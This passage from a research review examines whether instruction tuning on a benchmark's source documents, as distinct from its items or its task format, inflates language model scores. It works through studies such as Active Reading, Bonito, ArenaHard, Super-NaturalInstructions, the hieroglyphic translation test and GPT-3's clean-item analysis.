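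The benefit was much smaller when the model could consult the text. With a search system that placed relevant passages in the prompt, the original model scored 60.35% and the trained one 62.60%, a gain of 2.25 points compared with 16.7 from memory. The smaller gain is also uncertain, because there are about 17 questions per article and results on questions about the same article may be correlated. If the correlation between two such results is 0.1, the standard error of the gain is about 1.2 points, even after accounting for both models answering the same questions.

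Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, compared several ways of turning source documents into training data. In their own method, a model proposes ways to study a document, such as making a timeline or quizzing itself, and then carries them out. They applied it to the documents behind two tests. SimpleWikiQA has 3,449 obscure factual questions, each with at least one Wikipedia article as a reference, and FinanceBench has questions about companies' financial disclosures. All the models below are versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and each method of rewriting produced about four billion words.

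| Training on the test's source documents | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, fact-finding questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading, without knowledge of the test | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Active Reading, aimed at the test | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| None, but with the documents in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% |

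In the last row, the model had no training but was given the documents, and it answered 65.9% of the SimpleWikiQA questions correctly. It could therefore handle the questions and their format, but lacked the facts. In the version aimed at the test, the model first generated likely test questions and then planned its studies around them. This raised the SimpleWikiQA score by 3 points but lowered the FinanceBench score by almost 5, so preparing for the particular test was not the main source of the gains.

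With this much generated text, however, source overlap becomes harder to separate from item overlap. Lin and colleagues took 100 test questions and checked whether the generated texts contained the answers. At 75 passages per document, every method had covered most of them. Some of the generated questions probably reword test questions. But coverage did not determine which method worked best, since the generated questions and answers covered the most test answers and still led to lower scores than Active Reading. The team suggests that Active Reading did better because its texts were more varied.

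The SimpleWikiQA documents make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia, and a developer would be unlikely to choose just those articles by accident. When the team added 4 or 16 times as many other Wikipedia articles, scores fell substantially, but they recovered after the team raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) and mixed in more ordinary pre-training text. In the largest run, material about the test's articles was only 2.5% of the training data, but the model still trained on it for the same 5,000 steps, so the amount of training per article had not fallen.

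A final model was trained on all six million Wikipedia articles, rewritten as one trillion tokens, with no extra weight on the test's articles. Its score on SimpleQA, the larger test that SimpleWikiQA comes from, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%. On Natural Questions, which also draws on Wikipedia, its score rose only from 29.0% to 31.2%.

In both the narrow and the broad training, the model saw the documents behind most of the test questions, so the share of seen items, p, was high. The gain per seen item, d, was much larger in the narrow training, at about 59 points on SimpleWikiQA against 16 on SimpleQA. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the tests and training settings differ, but they suggest that d can vary for the same source. A tuning collection that covers a whole corpus evenly may raise p close to 1 but inflate scores much less than one that concentrates on the test's own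 articles.

Both studies covered the same-source half of the four-way design, since generated questions practise the test's task, while paraphrases and descriptions of relations are different tasks. Neither trained a comparison model on the same kinds of material about unrelated documents. This omission matters little for obscure facts, because a model cannot learn who won a particular award from articles about other people. It matters more for QuALITY, where better general reading or reasoning could also raise the score.

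### When the source and the task change together

In other experiments, the training data resembles the test in both content and task. An earlier example comes from *Learning to Generate Instruction Tuning Datasets for Zero-Shot Task Adaptation*, by Nayak, Nan and colleagues (2024). They trained Bonito, a model that turns a passage into a task of a requested type, on 1.65 million examples from existing tuning datasets. They then used it to write tasks from the unlabelled text of seven datasets. For PubMedQA, it wrote yes/no questions from 211,269 passages.

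The team compared models trained on these tasks with models that continued pre-training on the same text. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the accuracy of a model's answers with their completeness. For models that had already been instruction-tuned, training on the generated tasks raised the average score by 22.1 points, while training on the plain text lowered it by 0.8. Among models without instruction tuning, those trained on the generated tasks scored 33.1 points higher than those trained on the plain text.

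Both methods used the same source text, so the gap comes from the form of the training. The tests supply their passages, so remembering facts from the source helps less. Bonito also wrote yes/no questions for a yes/no test, and a model might have gained almost as much from yes/no questions about unrelated texts. However, Nayak and colleagues report that models already specialised in a test's type of task improved further with Bonito's tasks. That suggests some benefit beyond learning the answer format, though it could also come from more practice. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that turning text into tasks helps than that the choice of source matters.

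The chat benchmark *ArenaHard* raises the same difficulty. It consists of 500 difficult English prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports an experiment on whether access to the site's data helps a developer on this benchmark. The researchers tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere. Data from the site made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Each copy trained for 1,300 steps of 128 examples.

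GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers to chat prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The win rate was 23.5% without data from the site, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across school and university subjects, did not improve; they were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

Repeated prompts could account for some of the gain. Of the prompts people sent to the site in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, and 9% had at least a close match. *The Leaderboard Illusion* calls ArenaHard a held-out set, but its description of the experiment doesn't mention searching the training data for copies of the test prompts. If 9% of the test prompts had a close match there, they could add at most 9 points to the win rate, even if the tuned model won all of them and the other copy of the model won none. The observed gain was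 26.4 points. The 9-point limit is only a rough guide, because a training set that spans many months might contain more matches than a single pair of months.

Most of the gain probably came from new but similar material. It may reflect the topics that the site's users favour, which lean towards puzzles, mathematics and programming. It may equally reflect practice in writing the kind of chat answer that a judge prefers. The copy tuned without the site's data had less of both, so the experiment varies source and task together and cannot show how much each contributed. Tuning another copy on chat conversations from a different website would help to separate them.

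The operators of Chatbot Arena objected that the result does not apply to their leaderboard, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and a language model as judge, not human votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* states in its abstract that the 112% relative gain was on ArenaHard, and elsewhere cites a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the site's rankings. That correlation describes models in general and may not hold for a model tuned on the site's own data, so the size of any gain in human votes remains unknown. The dispute makes little difference to the narrower question of whether data from a benchmark's source can raise the benchmark score.

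### How much task practice can explain

Task practice can produce gains of this size with little or no help from the source. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided them into models trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to describe adding instruction data to pre-training. To compare models of different sizes fairly, they fitted the equation

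accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN.

Here r is the score from guessing and C is the pre-training computation. Above the threshold c, accuracy rises with the logarithm of C at the rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same amount of computation. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then trained every model on the same additional data for each benchmark. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections. After this training, the newer models led by only half a point on each test, and neither lead was statistically significant. The older models had gained much more, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

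The team also created a lead deliberately by tuning some of the older models on the practice data and leaving the others unchanged. The tuned models gained 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After the team tuned all the models further on practice data, the difference fell to 0.6 points on both tests.

Another comparison kept the questions the same but changed the format. ARC and HellaSwag are usually scored by which answer the model gives the highest probability, and newer models had no clear lead under this scoring. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. If newer models had only memorised more of the questions or their source texts, they should have had some advantage in both formats. This argument is not conclusive, because a model may be unable to use facts in one format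 that it learned in another, as the study of Olmo 3's training checkpoints found. But familiarity with multiple choice is a simpler explanation for the pattern.

These results show that task practice alone can raise a score by 8 points. If a developer tunes a model on questions about Wikipedia articles and it gains 8 points on a Wikipedia test, that gain alone is not enough to show that source overlap had an effect.

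However, the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues does not rule out a source effect. The lead it reports is an average over two groups of models, so the effect would cancel out if both groups had read the benchmarks' source texts to a similar extent. The practice data also had some source overlap, since one of the two mathematics collections, MetaMathQA, consists largely of reworked problems from the training sets of GSM8K and another benchmark.

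Spiesberger and colleagues instead split the items within each benchmark, tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half of them, and tested it on both halves. They also searched the model's training data for reworded test problems. Some of the training sets they built contained exact copies, and others contained versions that kept a problem's logic but changed its wording or details. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote worked solutions for the training data. The benchmarks were MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories; ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles; and MBPP, a set of short programming problems. For each, the team chose a related benchmark to check for wider improvement.

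| Benchmark and training data | Before tuning | Half with copies in training | Other half | Related benchmark, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% → 27.7% |
| MuSR, reworked (three versions) | 66.0% | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3% → 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% → 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, reworked (four versions) | 36.9% | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 50.1% → 49.3–50.7% |
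| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% → 49.2% |
| MBPP, reworked | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on both halves. It had learned how to solve problems of this kind, and memory of particular stories added almost nothing. The worked solutions probably helped, since a better teacher model led to larger gains. By contrast, training on exact copies of half the MBPP problems raised scores by 16.6 points on that half and only 2.4 on the other, as one would expect from memorisation. The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret because Olmo 3's original training data already included exact copies of about half of that test.

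The related benchmarks give only weak evidence that the improvement was narrow. The team paired MuSR with TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles so hard for Olmo 3 that its score was close to guessing, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. They paired ZebraLogic with science questions from ARC, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The best match was between MBPP and HumanEval, which are both sets of programming problems, and there the reworked problems raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points.

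In a more realistic experiment, the team tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary instruction examples, then repeated the tuning with 500 of the examples replaced by reworked MuSR problems. These were four reworked versions of each of 125 test items, while another 125 test items had no reworked versions in the training data. The table below gives the lead of the models tuned with the MuSR problems over those tuned without them, after ten passes through the data.

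| Base model | Items with reworked versions in training | Other MuSR items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points | 3.9 points |

The last column is the difference of differences, which is the part of the gain that depends on having trained on a version of the item itself. In each model it is much smaller than the gain on the other items. With 125 items in each group, differences of 3 to 6 points could be due to chance. The Olmo 3 result is the least stable. After five passes, the two versions of the model were level on the other items, and part of the later gap appeared because the version trained without MuSR problems got worse.

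To test more directly whether related text helps by itself, the team searched Olmo 3's training data for the texts most similar to each benchmark's items, removed true duplicates and tuned the model on the rest. MuSR accuracy hardly changed, ending between 65.3% and 68.6%, and MBPP accuracy rose by 2.4 points, within the margin of error. ZebraLogic accuracy fell from 36.9% to 22.9%. Training on text about similar topics was therefore not enough to produce the gains from reworked problems.

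However, even the nearest texts were sometimes not very similar. For MuSR, the highest similarity was about 0.4, on a scale where 1 means that the model's vectors for two texts point in exactly the same direction. MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP also consist mainly of self-contained problems rather than questions about shared articles, so training on similar problems cannot supply a missing fact the way the Skarn Point summary would.

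## Experiments that remove shared sources and retrain

If source overlap raises a score, a model retrained without the shared sources should score lower. Makers of instruction-tuning collections have kept some training and test sources separate since 2021, but mainly as a precaution, without measuring the effect. Three studies from 2026 removed overlapping material and retrained, but only one removed every document used to build its test.

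### How tuning collections keep sources apart

Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, introduced Natural Instructions, a collection of 61 tasks with 193,000 examples. They took the instructions that dataset makers had given to paid workers and made each step a separate task. QASC, a set of questions that require combining facts, supplied seven tasks, including writing a fact, combining two facts, writing a question and answering it. Because these tasks were steps in making the same items, training a model to answer QASC questions may expose it to the exact questions it should produce in the question-writing task.

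The team split the tasks into training and test sets in four ways. In one, they held out a whole dataset to prevent leakage between tasks with the same source. They tuned BART, a small language model with 140 million parameters, and scored it with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording follows a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. For comparison, they ran the much larger GPT-3 without tuning it on the collection.

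| Split | Test tasks | BART, tuned | GPT-3, not tuned on the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Two from each of six categories | 32 | 24 |
| Leave one category out | Question writing | 17 | 33 |
| Leave one dataset out | Tasks from QASC | 51 | 22 |
| Leave one task out | QASC question writing | 56 | 33 |

BART scored 51 with the whole QASC dataset left out of training and 32 under the random split, where other tasks from the test datasets can stay in training. This is the reverse of what would be expected from source overlap, because the two splits test different tasks. The score also depends heavily on which dataset is left out, and BART scored 37 when it was Quoref, a reading test, instead of QASC.

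The gap between 56 and 51 looks more like a source effect, since the model that scored 56 had trained on the other six QASC tasks and the model that scored 51 had trained on none. But GPT-3, which had trained on neither set, scored 11 points higher on QASC question writing than on the QASC tasks together. Subtracting its gap gives

(56 − 51) − (33 − 22) = −6,

so there is no sign that the QASC material helped. Nor is the −6 good evidence that it hurt. A version of BART tuned without the written instructions scored 20 on question writing and 37 on the QASC tasks, the opposite order from GPT-3, so the relative difficulty of the two tests depends on the model. Scoring both tuned models on QASC question writing alone would have avoided the problem.

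The collection offers clearer evidence of the effect of task familiarity. Under the random split, BART was trained on some question-writing tasks and scored 46 on others. It scored 17 when the whole category was left out of training. GPT-3 scored 33 on both sets of test tasks, which suggests that they were about equally hard, so most of BART's 29-point drop probably came from not training on question-writing tasks. For answer-writing tasks, the drop was only 6 points, from 25 to 19.

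In the larger successor, Super-NaturalInstructions, Wang and colleagues reserved 12 task categories for testing and also barred training and test tasks from sharing a dataset. One of their test tasks comes from MC-TACO, a dataset about time and common sense, so the rule excludes the 18 other tasks that Mishra and colleagues had made from it. The collection has 1,040 English tasks, 119 of which are used for testing. Wang and colleagues trained on 757 of the remaining 921, so the rule seems to have removed about 160 training tasks. Training a second model with those tasks put back would have shown how much difference the rule made.

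The same rule is harder to apply when a developer merges collections. In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) combined eight collections into 1,991 tasks, and SQuAD appeared in almost all eight. Besides separating tasks by dataset, they searched for 13-word runs shared by training and evaluation tasks. When more than 1% of an evaluation task's examples matched a training task, they examined the pair by hand to decide whether the training task could give an unfair advantage. They checked about 14,000 pairs, roughly one in 13 of the nearly 190,000 possible pairs between the final collection's 1,545 training tasks and 122 evaluation tasks.

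They kept pairs that shared only "a broad contextual resource such as Wikipedia" and had unrelated outputs. This is defensible in practice because excluding everything made from Wikipedia would remove many of the available reading tasks, and a model cannot copy an answer that the training task does not contain. But it relies on the assumption that a source text helps a model only through the output attached to it. A model might also learn a fact from one task about an article and use it in another.

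Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, separated tasks by type instead. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation and reading comprehension. For each cluster they wanted to test, they tuned a separate model, called FLAN, using only data from other clusters. When two clusters were very similar, they held out both. For instance, they also removed the paraphrase tasks before testing whether a model could tell if one sentence follows from another.

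"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" describes holding out the test dataset's whole task cluster as more conservative than excluding only the test dataset. It does more to limit the model's familiarity with the task, but the clusters do not group datasets by source text. A FLAN model tested on BoolQ was not trained on any reading comprehension dataset, but its training data could include QNLI, which is in a different cluster and, like BoolQ, uses text from Wikipedia.

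### One article under two dataset names

Suppose one team makes a dataset called Coastal Claims, in which a model judges statements without seeing a passage. One item, based on a Wikipedia article, is "Skarn Point lost its last keeper in 1984", with the answer "true". Another team makes a reading test called Island Reader, which includes a paragraph from the same article and the question "When did Skarn Point lose its last keeper?" A developer tunes a model on Coastal Claims and tests it on Island Reader.

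The training item states the answer to the test question, yet the dataset rule allows it because the datasets have different names. Holding out clusters also allows it if the developer classifies judging claims and reading comprehension as different task types. A 13-word search misses the claim too, because it is only eight words long.

If Coastal Claims also included the article's paragraph, the search would flag the pair. A reviewer following Iyer and colleagues' policy could still keep it, on the grounds that "true" and "1984" are unrelated outputs.

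A list of the articles behind each dataset would expose the overlap immediately, whatever the datasets are called.

### Removing the documents behind a translation test

Toutou, Harb and Basta (2026), in *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation*, removed source documents directly. They studied models that translate Ancient Egyptian hieroglyphs into German, after finding that a released model scored 37.0 BLEU rather than the 61.5 its makers had reported. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The data come from the Thesaurus Linguae Aegyptiae, a digital collection of Egyptian texts, and include 18,669 usable training pairs but only 50 usable test sentences.

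The dataset's makers had split it by sentence, and all 33 documents that supplied test sentences also supplied training sentences. One document supplied 5 test sentences and 804 training sentences. Toutou and colleagues removed all the training sentences from these documents, which made up 28.4% of the data, and further trained a version of the translation system M2M-100 on the rest. This model is not an instruction-tuned language model, but the experiment tests document removal more directly than the studies of chat and web data do.

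They grouped the test sentences by how much of each German translation appeared in the original training data, measured in runs of eight characters.

| German translation in the original training data | Test sentences | BLEU before removal | BLEU after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete copy | 16 | 77.9 | 73.3 |
| 70–99% of it | 9 | 35.3 | 30.7 |
| Less than 70% | 25 | 39.6 | 40.3 |
| All sentences | 50 | 47.3 | 45.2 |

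The score on copied sentences stayed high partly because many of the copies came from other documents. Egyptian texts repeat set phrases, and 13 of the 16 copied sentences are medical instructions such as "Werde getrunken" ("be drunk"). "Werde gekocht" ("be cooked") occurs 87 times in the training data, across many independent papyri, so removing the papyrus that supplied the test sentence leaves other copies in place. Of the 16 translations, 8 were still in the training data after the removal.

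The hieroglyphs are little help in finding these copies. For 10 of the 16 sentences, at least one training example had the same German translation but almost entirely different hieroglyphs. The lighthouse example is the reverse, since the document recurs but the test item does not. Toutou and colleagues recommend splitting the data by document and then removing repeated translations.

The 25 sentences in the "less than 70%" group are more informative about source overlap. The documents they came from were in the original training data, but their translations mostly were not. The score on these sentences rose by 0.7 points when the documents were removed. It should have fallen if familiarity with a document had helped the model translate its other sentences.

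This result is weak evidence against a source effect because the team continued training the model in the "before" column instead of starting again from an untuned one. That model had already trained on the 33 documents, and the team used a lower learning rate, so it may have retained what it learned from them. The team also chose the version that scored best on 75 validation sentences, 23 of which had translations that appeared in the original training data, which could favour a version that had retained repeated phrases. Comparing the eight copied sentences that remained after the removal with the eight that did not would help to separate the effect of lasting memory from that of the remaining copies.

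The test is also very small. For the original model, the 95% confidence interval on the 34 sentences without a complete copy ran from 25.0 to 50.9. Comparing two versions of the model on the same sentences reduces the uncertainty, but the test could still miss a loss of several points. A model can also gain little from memorization on a translation test, as on a reading test that includes the passages.

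### Removing similar prompts from chat data

In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed similar text but not its source. They built tuning data from 250,333 English prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of a million conversations from sites such as Chatbot Arena. A teacher model generated the responses using a method called CoDIT, which chose, from the plausible next tokens at each step, the one whose probability rose most from the teacher's pre-trained version to its finished version. They wanted to pass on the ability to follow instructions without the teacher's stored knowledge.

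The log contained many prompts from the benchmarks the team used. The team measured overlap in runs of 13 characters, much shorter than the 13-word runs in other filters, and counted two prompts as similar if their overlap score was at least 0.8 out of 1. The log had a match for 51% of the 80 prompts in MT-Bench, 39% of the 805 in AlpacaEval 2.0, and 2% of the 1,024 in WildBench. All three are chat benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers.

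The team removed the similar prompts from their own data and from competing datasets, then tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 80,000 examples from each. The table compares the results with those from the full datasets, which had 87,498 to 778,380 examples. AlpacaEval scores are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, and WildBench scores come from a judge's ratings.

| Tuning data | Origin of the prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0, full → filtered | WildBench, full → filtered |
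|---|---|---|---|
| CoDIT, Gemma 3 as teacher | LMSYS chat log | 72.9% → 69.6% | 54.1 → 52.1 |
| CoDIT, Qwen3-8B as teacher | LMSYS chat log | 55.3% → 53.5% | 48.3 → 46.8 |
| Gemma-2-LMSYS | LMSYS chat log | 31.9% → 30.1% | 36.2 → 33.8 |
| WildChat | Another chat log | 9.5% → 8.5% | 21.7 → 19.8 |
| Magpie-Pro | Written by a model | 31.6% → 32.2% | 26.9 → 26.5 |
| WebR-Pro | Rewritten web text | 34.5% → 35.9% | 37.2 → 39.4 |

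CoDIT kept its large lead, which is what the team wanted to show. The experiment is less informative about the size of the overlap effect, because the team filtered the data and cut it to 80,000 examples at the same time. The AlpacaEval results alone suggest a small effect, because the three datasets from the LMSYS log lost 1.7 to 3.3 points while Magpie-Pro and WebR-Pro gained slightly. But the same three datasets also lost 1.5 to 2.5 points on WildBench, which had almost no overlap with the log. Most of their loss may therefore come from having fewer examples, although Magpie-Pro shrank by a similar proportion and its scores hardly changed. The test also left out MT-Bench, where the overlap was greatest.

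Even a perfectly matched comparison would have tested only item overlap, because the remaining prompts still came from the same log, and probably from many of the same users and conversations. If someone on the site had asked two questions about Skarn Point and only one matched a benchmark prompt, the filter would have deleted that one and kept the other. So a null result cannot show that sharing a source has no effect.

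A separate experiment in the paper comes closer to changing the source. Ichinose and colleagues applied CoDIT to the WebR-Pro prompts, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Llama 3.1 8B as the student. The resulting model scored 45.4 on WildBench, compared with 46.8 when the same teacher and student used 80,000 filtered LMSYS prompts. The two sets of prompts are similar in size, so replacing chat prompts with prompts made from web text seems to have lowered the score only slightly. However, the LMSYS log is not the source of WildBench, so the comparison concerns the style and topics of chat in general.

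### Removing matching documents before pre-training

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, retrained from scratch, which avoids the main weakness of the hieroglyphic experiment. They were studying whether a model does better on a benchmark when its pre-training text uses words at similar rates. They measured the match with

H(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log P(w),

where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w and P(w) is the share in the training text. A lower value means a closer match. The team kept the 20% of documents in DCLM, a large web corpus, that best matched seven benchmarks, including HellaSwag and SWAG. A model with 1.34 billion parameters then averaged 62.39% on those benchmarks, compared with 58.26% for a model trained on a random 20%.

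To test whether copied benchmark items explained this lead of about 4 points, the team searched DCLM's 630 million documents for 13-word sequences from 12 benchmarks and removed every document with a match, 0.13% of the total. They then selected documents again from the remainder and trained new models on 70 billion tokens each. The model trained on documents with matched vocabulary scored 62.17%, and the one trained on random documents scored 58.77%. After the removal, both scores had changed by about as much as scores vary between repeated training runs.

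This filter removed whole documents, but only those that shared wording with a benchmark. It would have kept an article that supplied the facts for a question in different words. The filter was more likely to catch source documents for benchmarks that quote passages from their sources, as BoolQ does. In a sample of up to a million DCLM documents, 3.1% of BoolQ's items had a match, the highest share of any of the 12 benchmarks. But the scores after retraining cover only the seven benchmarks used for selection, which do not include BoolQ.

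Those seven benchmarks had so little overlap that removing it could hardly have changed the average. DCLM contained matches for 161 of their 36,934 test items, including 80 in HellaSwag and 65 in SciQ, a set of 1,000 science questions. The average gives each benchmark equal weight, so the matched items account for about 1.2% of it. Even if exposure had raised accuracy on them by 20 points, the average would have risen by only about 0.2 points. The experiment shows convincingly that copied text did not produce the 4-point lead, but it gives almost no information about how much a model gains from each source document it has seen.

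The effect of vocabulary is more relevant to overlap across a whole corpus. In averages over three training runs, selecting documents by word frequency raised the score on the seven benchmarks from 58.9% to 62.5%, while the score on four others stayed close to 46%. When Kim and colleagues instead chose documents to match BoolQ and two other benchmarks, a larger model trained on them scored 1.7 points lower on the original seven than a model trained on random documents. The gain therefore depends partly on which benchmarks the training text resembles.

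A tuning set made from a benchmark's source corpus might help in the same way, even after a developer removes all of the test's source documents. But these models chose answers by comparing the probabilities of the options, a format in which familiar wording is especially likely to matter. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the effect persists after instruction tuning.

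## Scores on seen and unseen sources within one text benchmark

A cheaper design needs no retraining. Researchers compare an existing model's scores on seen and unseen items within one benchmark.

Most of these studies concern pre-training, so their results apply only partly to instruction tuning. In pre-training, a single article is a tiny share of the text and usually comes without questions, so tuning on several tasks about it could have a larger effect. Unequal difficulty and small groups are a problem at both stages.

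### Passages without their questions

The best-known comparison concerns GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) had meant to remove benchmark text from the training data, but a bug left much of it in, and retraining would have cost too much. After training, they searched the data and flagged every test item that shared a run of words with it, usually 13 words long. They called the remaining items clean.

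The table shows six of the benchmarks. PIQA tests practical knowledge of everyday objects. Scores are F1 for the first three and accuracy for the others.

| Benchmark | Flagged items | Score | Clean items | Score | Flagged minus clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 7,315 | 44.3 | 38 | 54.1 | −9.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 11,136 | 69.9 | 737 | 68.4 | +1.5 |
| DROP | 8,898 | 37.0 | 638 | 29.5 | +7.5 |
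| BoolQ | 1,955 | 75.8 | 1,315 | 76.3 | −0.5 |
| PIQA | 526 | 89.9 | 1,312 | 79.3 | +10.6 |
| LAMBADA | 2,209 | 86.9 | 2,944 | 86.0 | +0.9 |

The search flagged over 90% of the items in QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP. Brown and colleagues inspected some of these overlaps by hand, and in every case the training data contained the passage but not the question or answer. They concluded that the model gains "only background information" and cannot have memorised the answer to a particular question. They did not consider having read a DROP passage before a meaningful form of cheating, because the test supplies the passage anyway.

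Background information that includes the answer to a question, as the Skarn Point article does, can help a model that has never seen the question. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, lists a source document without its questions among the kinds of contamination that raise scores.

Benchmark makers still use a version of the 2020 argument. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand research papers, argues that recalling isolated content is rarely enough because the questions require evidence from several parts of a long paper. Angulo and colleagues similarly recommend countering this kind of exposure with questions that combine several sources. But combining parts of one paper is a weaker safeguard, because a model trained on that paper has seen all of its parts.

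GPT-3's scores on the three heavily flagged tests do not establish whether having seen the source texts helped. The model did better on the flagged items in DROP and SQuAD 2.0 but worse on those in QuAC, where the 38 clean questions probably come from five or six conversations. DROP has around 15 questions per passage, so its 638 clean questions may represent only about 40 passages. If the design effect is about 9, as Miller's figures for DROP imply, DROP's 7.5-point gap has a standard error of about 5 points. Brown and colleagues thought it more likely that the clean questions were of a slightly different kind.

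BoolQ allows a better comparison because both groups are large. Its questions are usually too short to contain a 13-word run, so most matches must come from the Wikipedia passage. GPT-3 scored half a point lower on the flagged items, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. Having seen the passage before is therefore unlikely to help much, at least when the test includes the passage.

Errors in the grouping could still hide a small benefit. Brown and colleagues searched all of their filtered web text, but GPT-3 trained on only 40% of it, so it was not trained on some of the flagged passages. The clean group may also contain some seen sources, because where the original filter worked, it usually removed only the matching words and about 200 characters around them, leaving the rest of the article in the training data.

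PIQA has the largest gap of the six, with GPT-3 scoring 10.6 points higher on flagged items than on the rest. The overlap plausibly came from shared sources. PIQA's test set came out after OpenAI had assembled GPT-3's training data, but that data included some of the web pages the question writers had used. However, removing the flagged items lowered the score of a model 25 times smaller by about as much as GPT-3's, although the smaller model had much less capacity to memorise. Brown and colleagues therefore suspected that the questions workers had copied from web pages were easier, but said they could not prove it. The smaller model had trained on the same kind of data, so it is not an unexposed comparison.

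### When almost no unseen passages remain

FLAN's developers repeated the check on their own model, whose pre-training data was about five times larger than GPT-3's. They searched only the pre-training text, not the instruction-tuning data. They too found that almost all the overlaps in DROP and SQuAD 2.0 involved only the passage. Both the question and the answer matched in five SQuAD 2.0 items and no DROP items.

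| Benchmark | All items | Score | Clean items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,536 | 22.4 | 61 | 33.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 11,873 | 41.3 | 106 | 38.7 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 1,000 | 48.1 | 14 | 57.1 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 1,000 | 42.9 | 21 | 38.1 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 76.5 | 2,515 | 76.3 |

On DROP, FLAN scored over 10 points higher on clean items than on the whole test, while GPT-3 scored lower on clean items. Neither result is good evidence about source overlap. FLAN's 61 clean questions may come from only about four passages, and the standard error is probably around 15 points, so one or two easy passages could produce the whole difference.

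The first two rounds of ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if a statement follows from a passage, have even fewer clean items. Both rounds take their passages from Wikipedia, and FLAN's developers think their training data included a more recent copy of Wikipedia than GPT-3's did. As training data comes to cover all of Wikipedia, any benchmark drawn from it will have almost no unseen items left to compare with the seen ones.

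BoolQ again has large flagged and clean groups. The totals imply that FLAN scored about 77.2% on flagged items, roughly one point more than on clean ones, with a standard error of almost 2 points. This agrees with the GPT-3 result. The search flagged only 23% of BoolQ's items for FLAN but 60% for GPT-3, despite FLAN's larger corpus. Differences in how each team collected or cleaned its text may explain this, but the gap suggests that word matches are an unreliable guide to which articles were in a model's training data.

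Recent audits concentrate on leaked questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a search tool for very large text collections, found both the question and the answer for a large majority of the benchmark entries it flagged. All of its categories require the question to appear, so they exclude cases where the training data contains only the source article. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checks whether a model can reproduce test items. For DROP, its loosest rule requires the full question, a stricter one adds the passage, and the strictest adds an answer. A model that could recite every DROP passage but none of the questions would therefore count as clean.

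### Shared answers in fine-tuning data

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, studied a stage closer to instruction tuning. They examined three sets of factual questions whose makers randomly split the question-answer pairs into training and test sets. Between 58% and 72% of test questions had an answer that also appeared in the training set. The researchers checked 1,000 questions from each test set by hand and found that 28% to 34% were rewordings of training questions.

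The table gives the share of correct answers on Natural Questions, one of the three sets. T5 and BART were fine-tuned on the training questions and answered without retrieving any text. Fusion-in-Decoder first retrieved 100 Wikipedia passages for each question. The last method found the most similar training question and copied its answer.

| Method | Reworded training question | Only the answer in training | Neither in training |
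|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| BART | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
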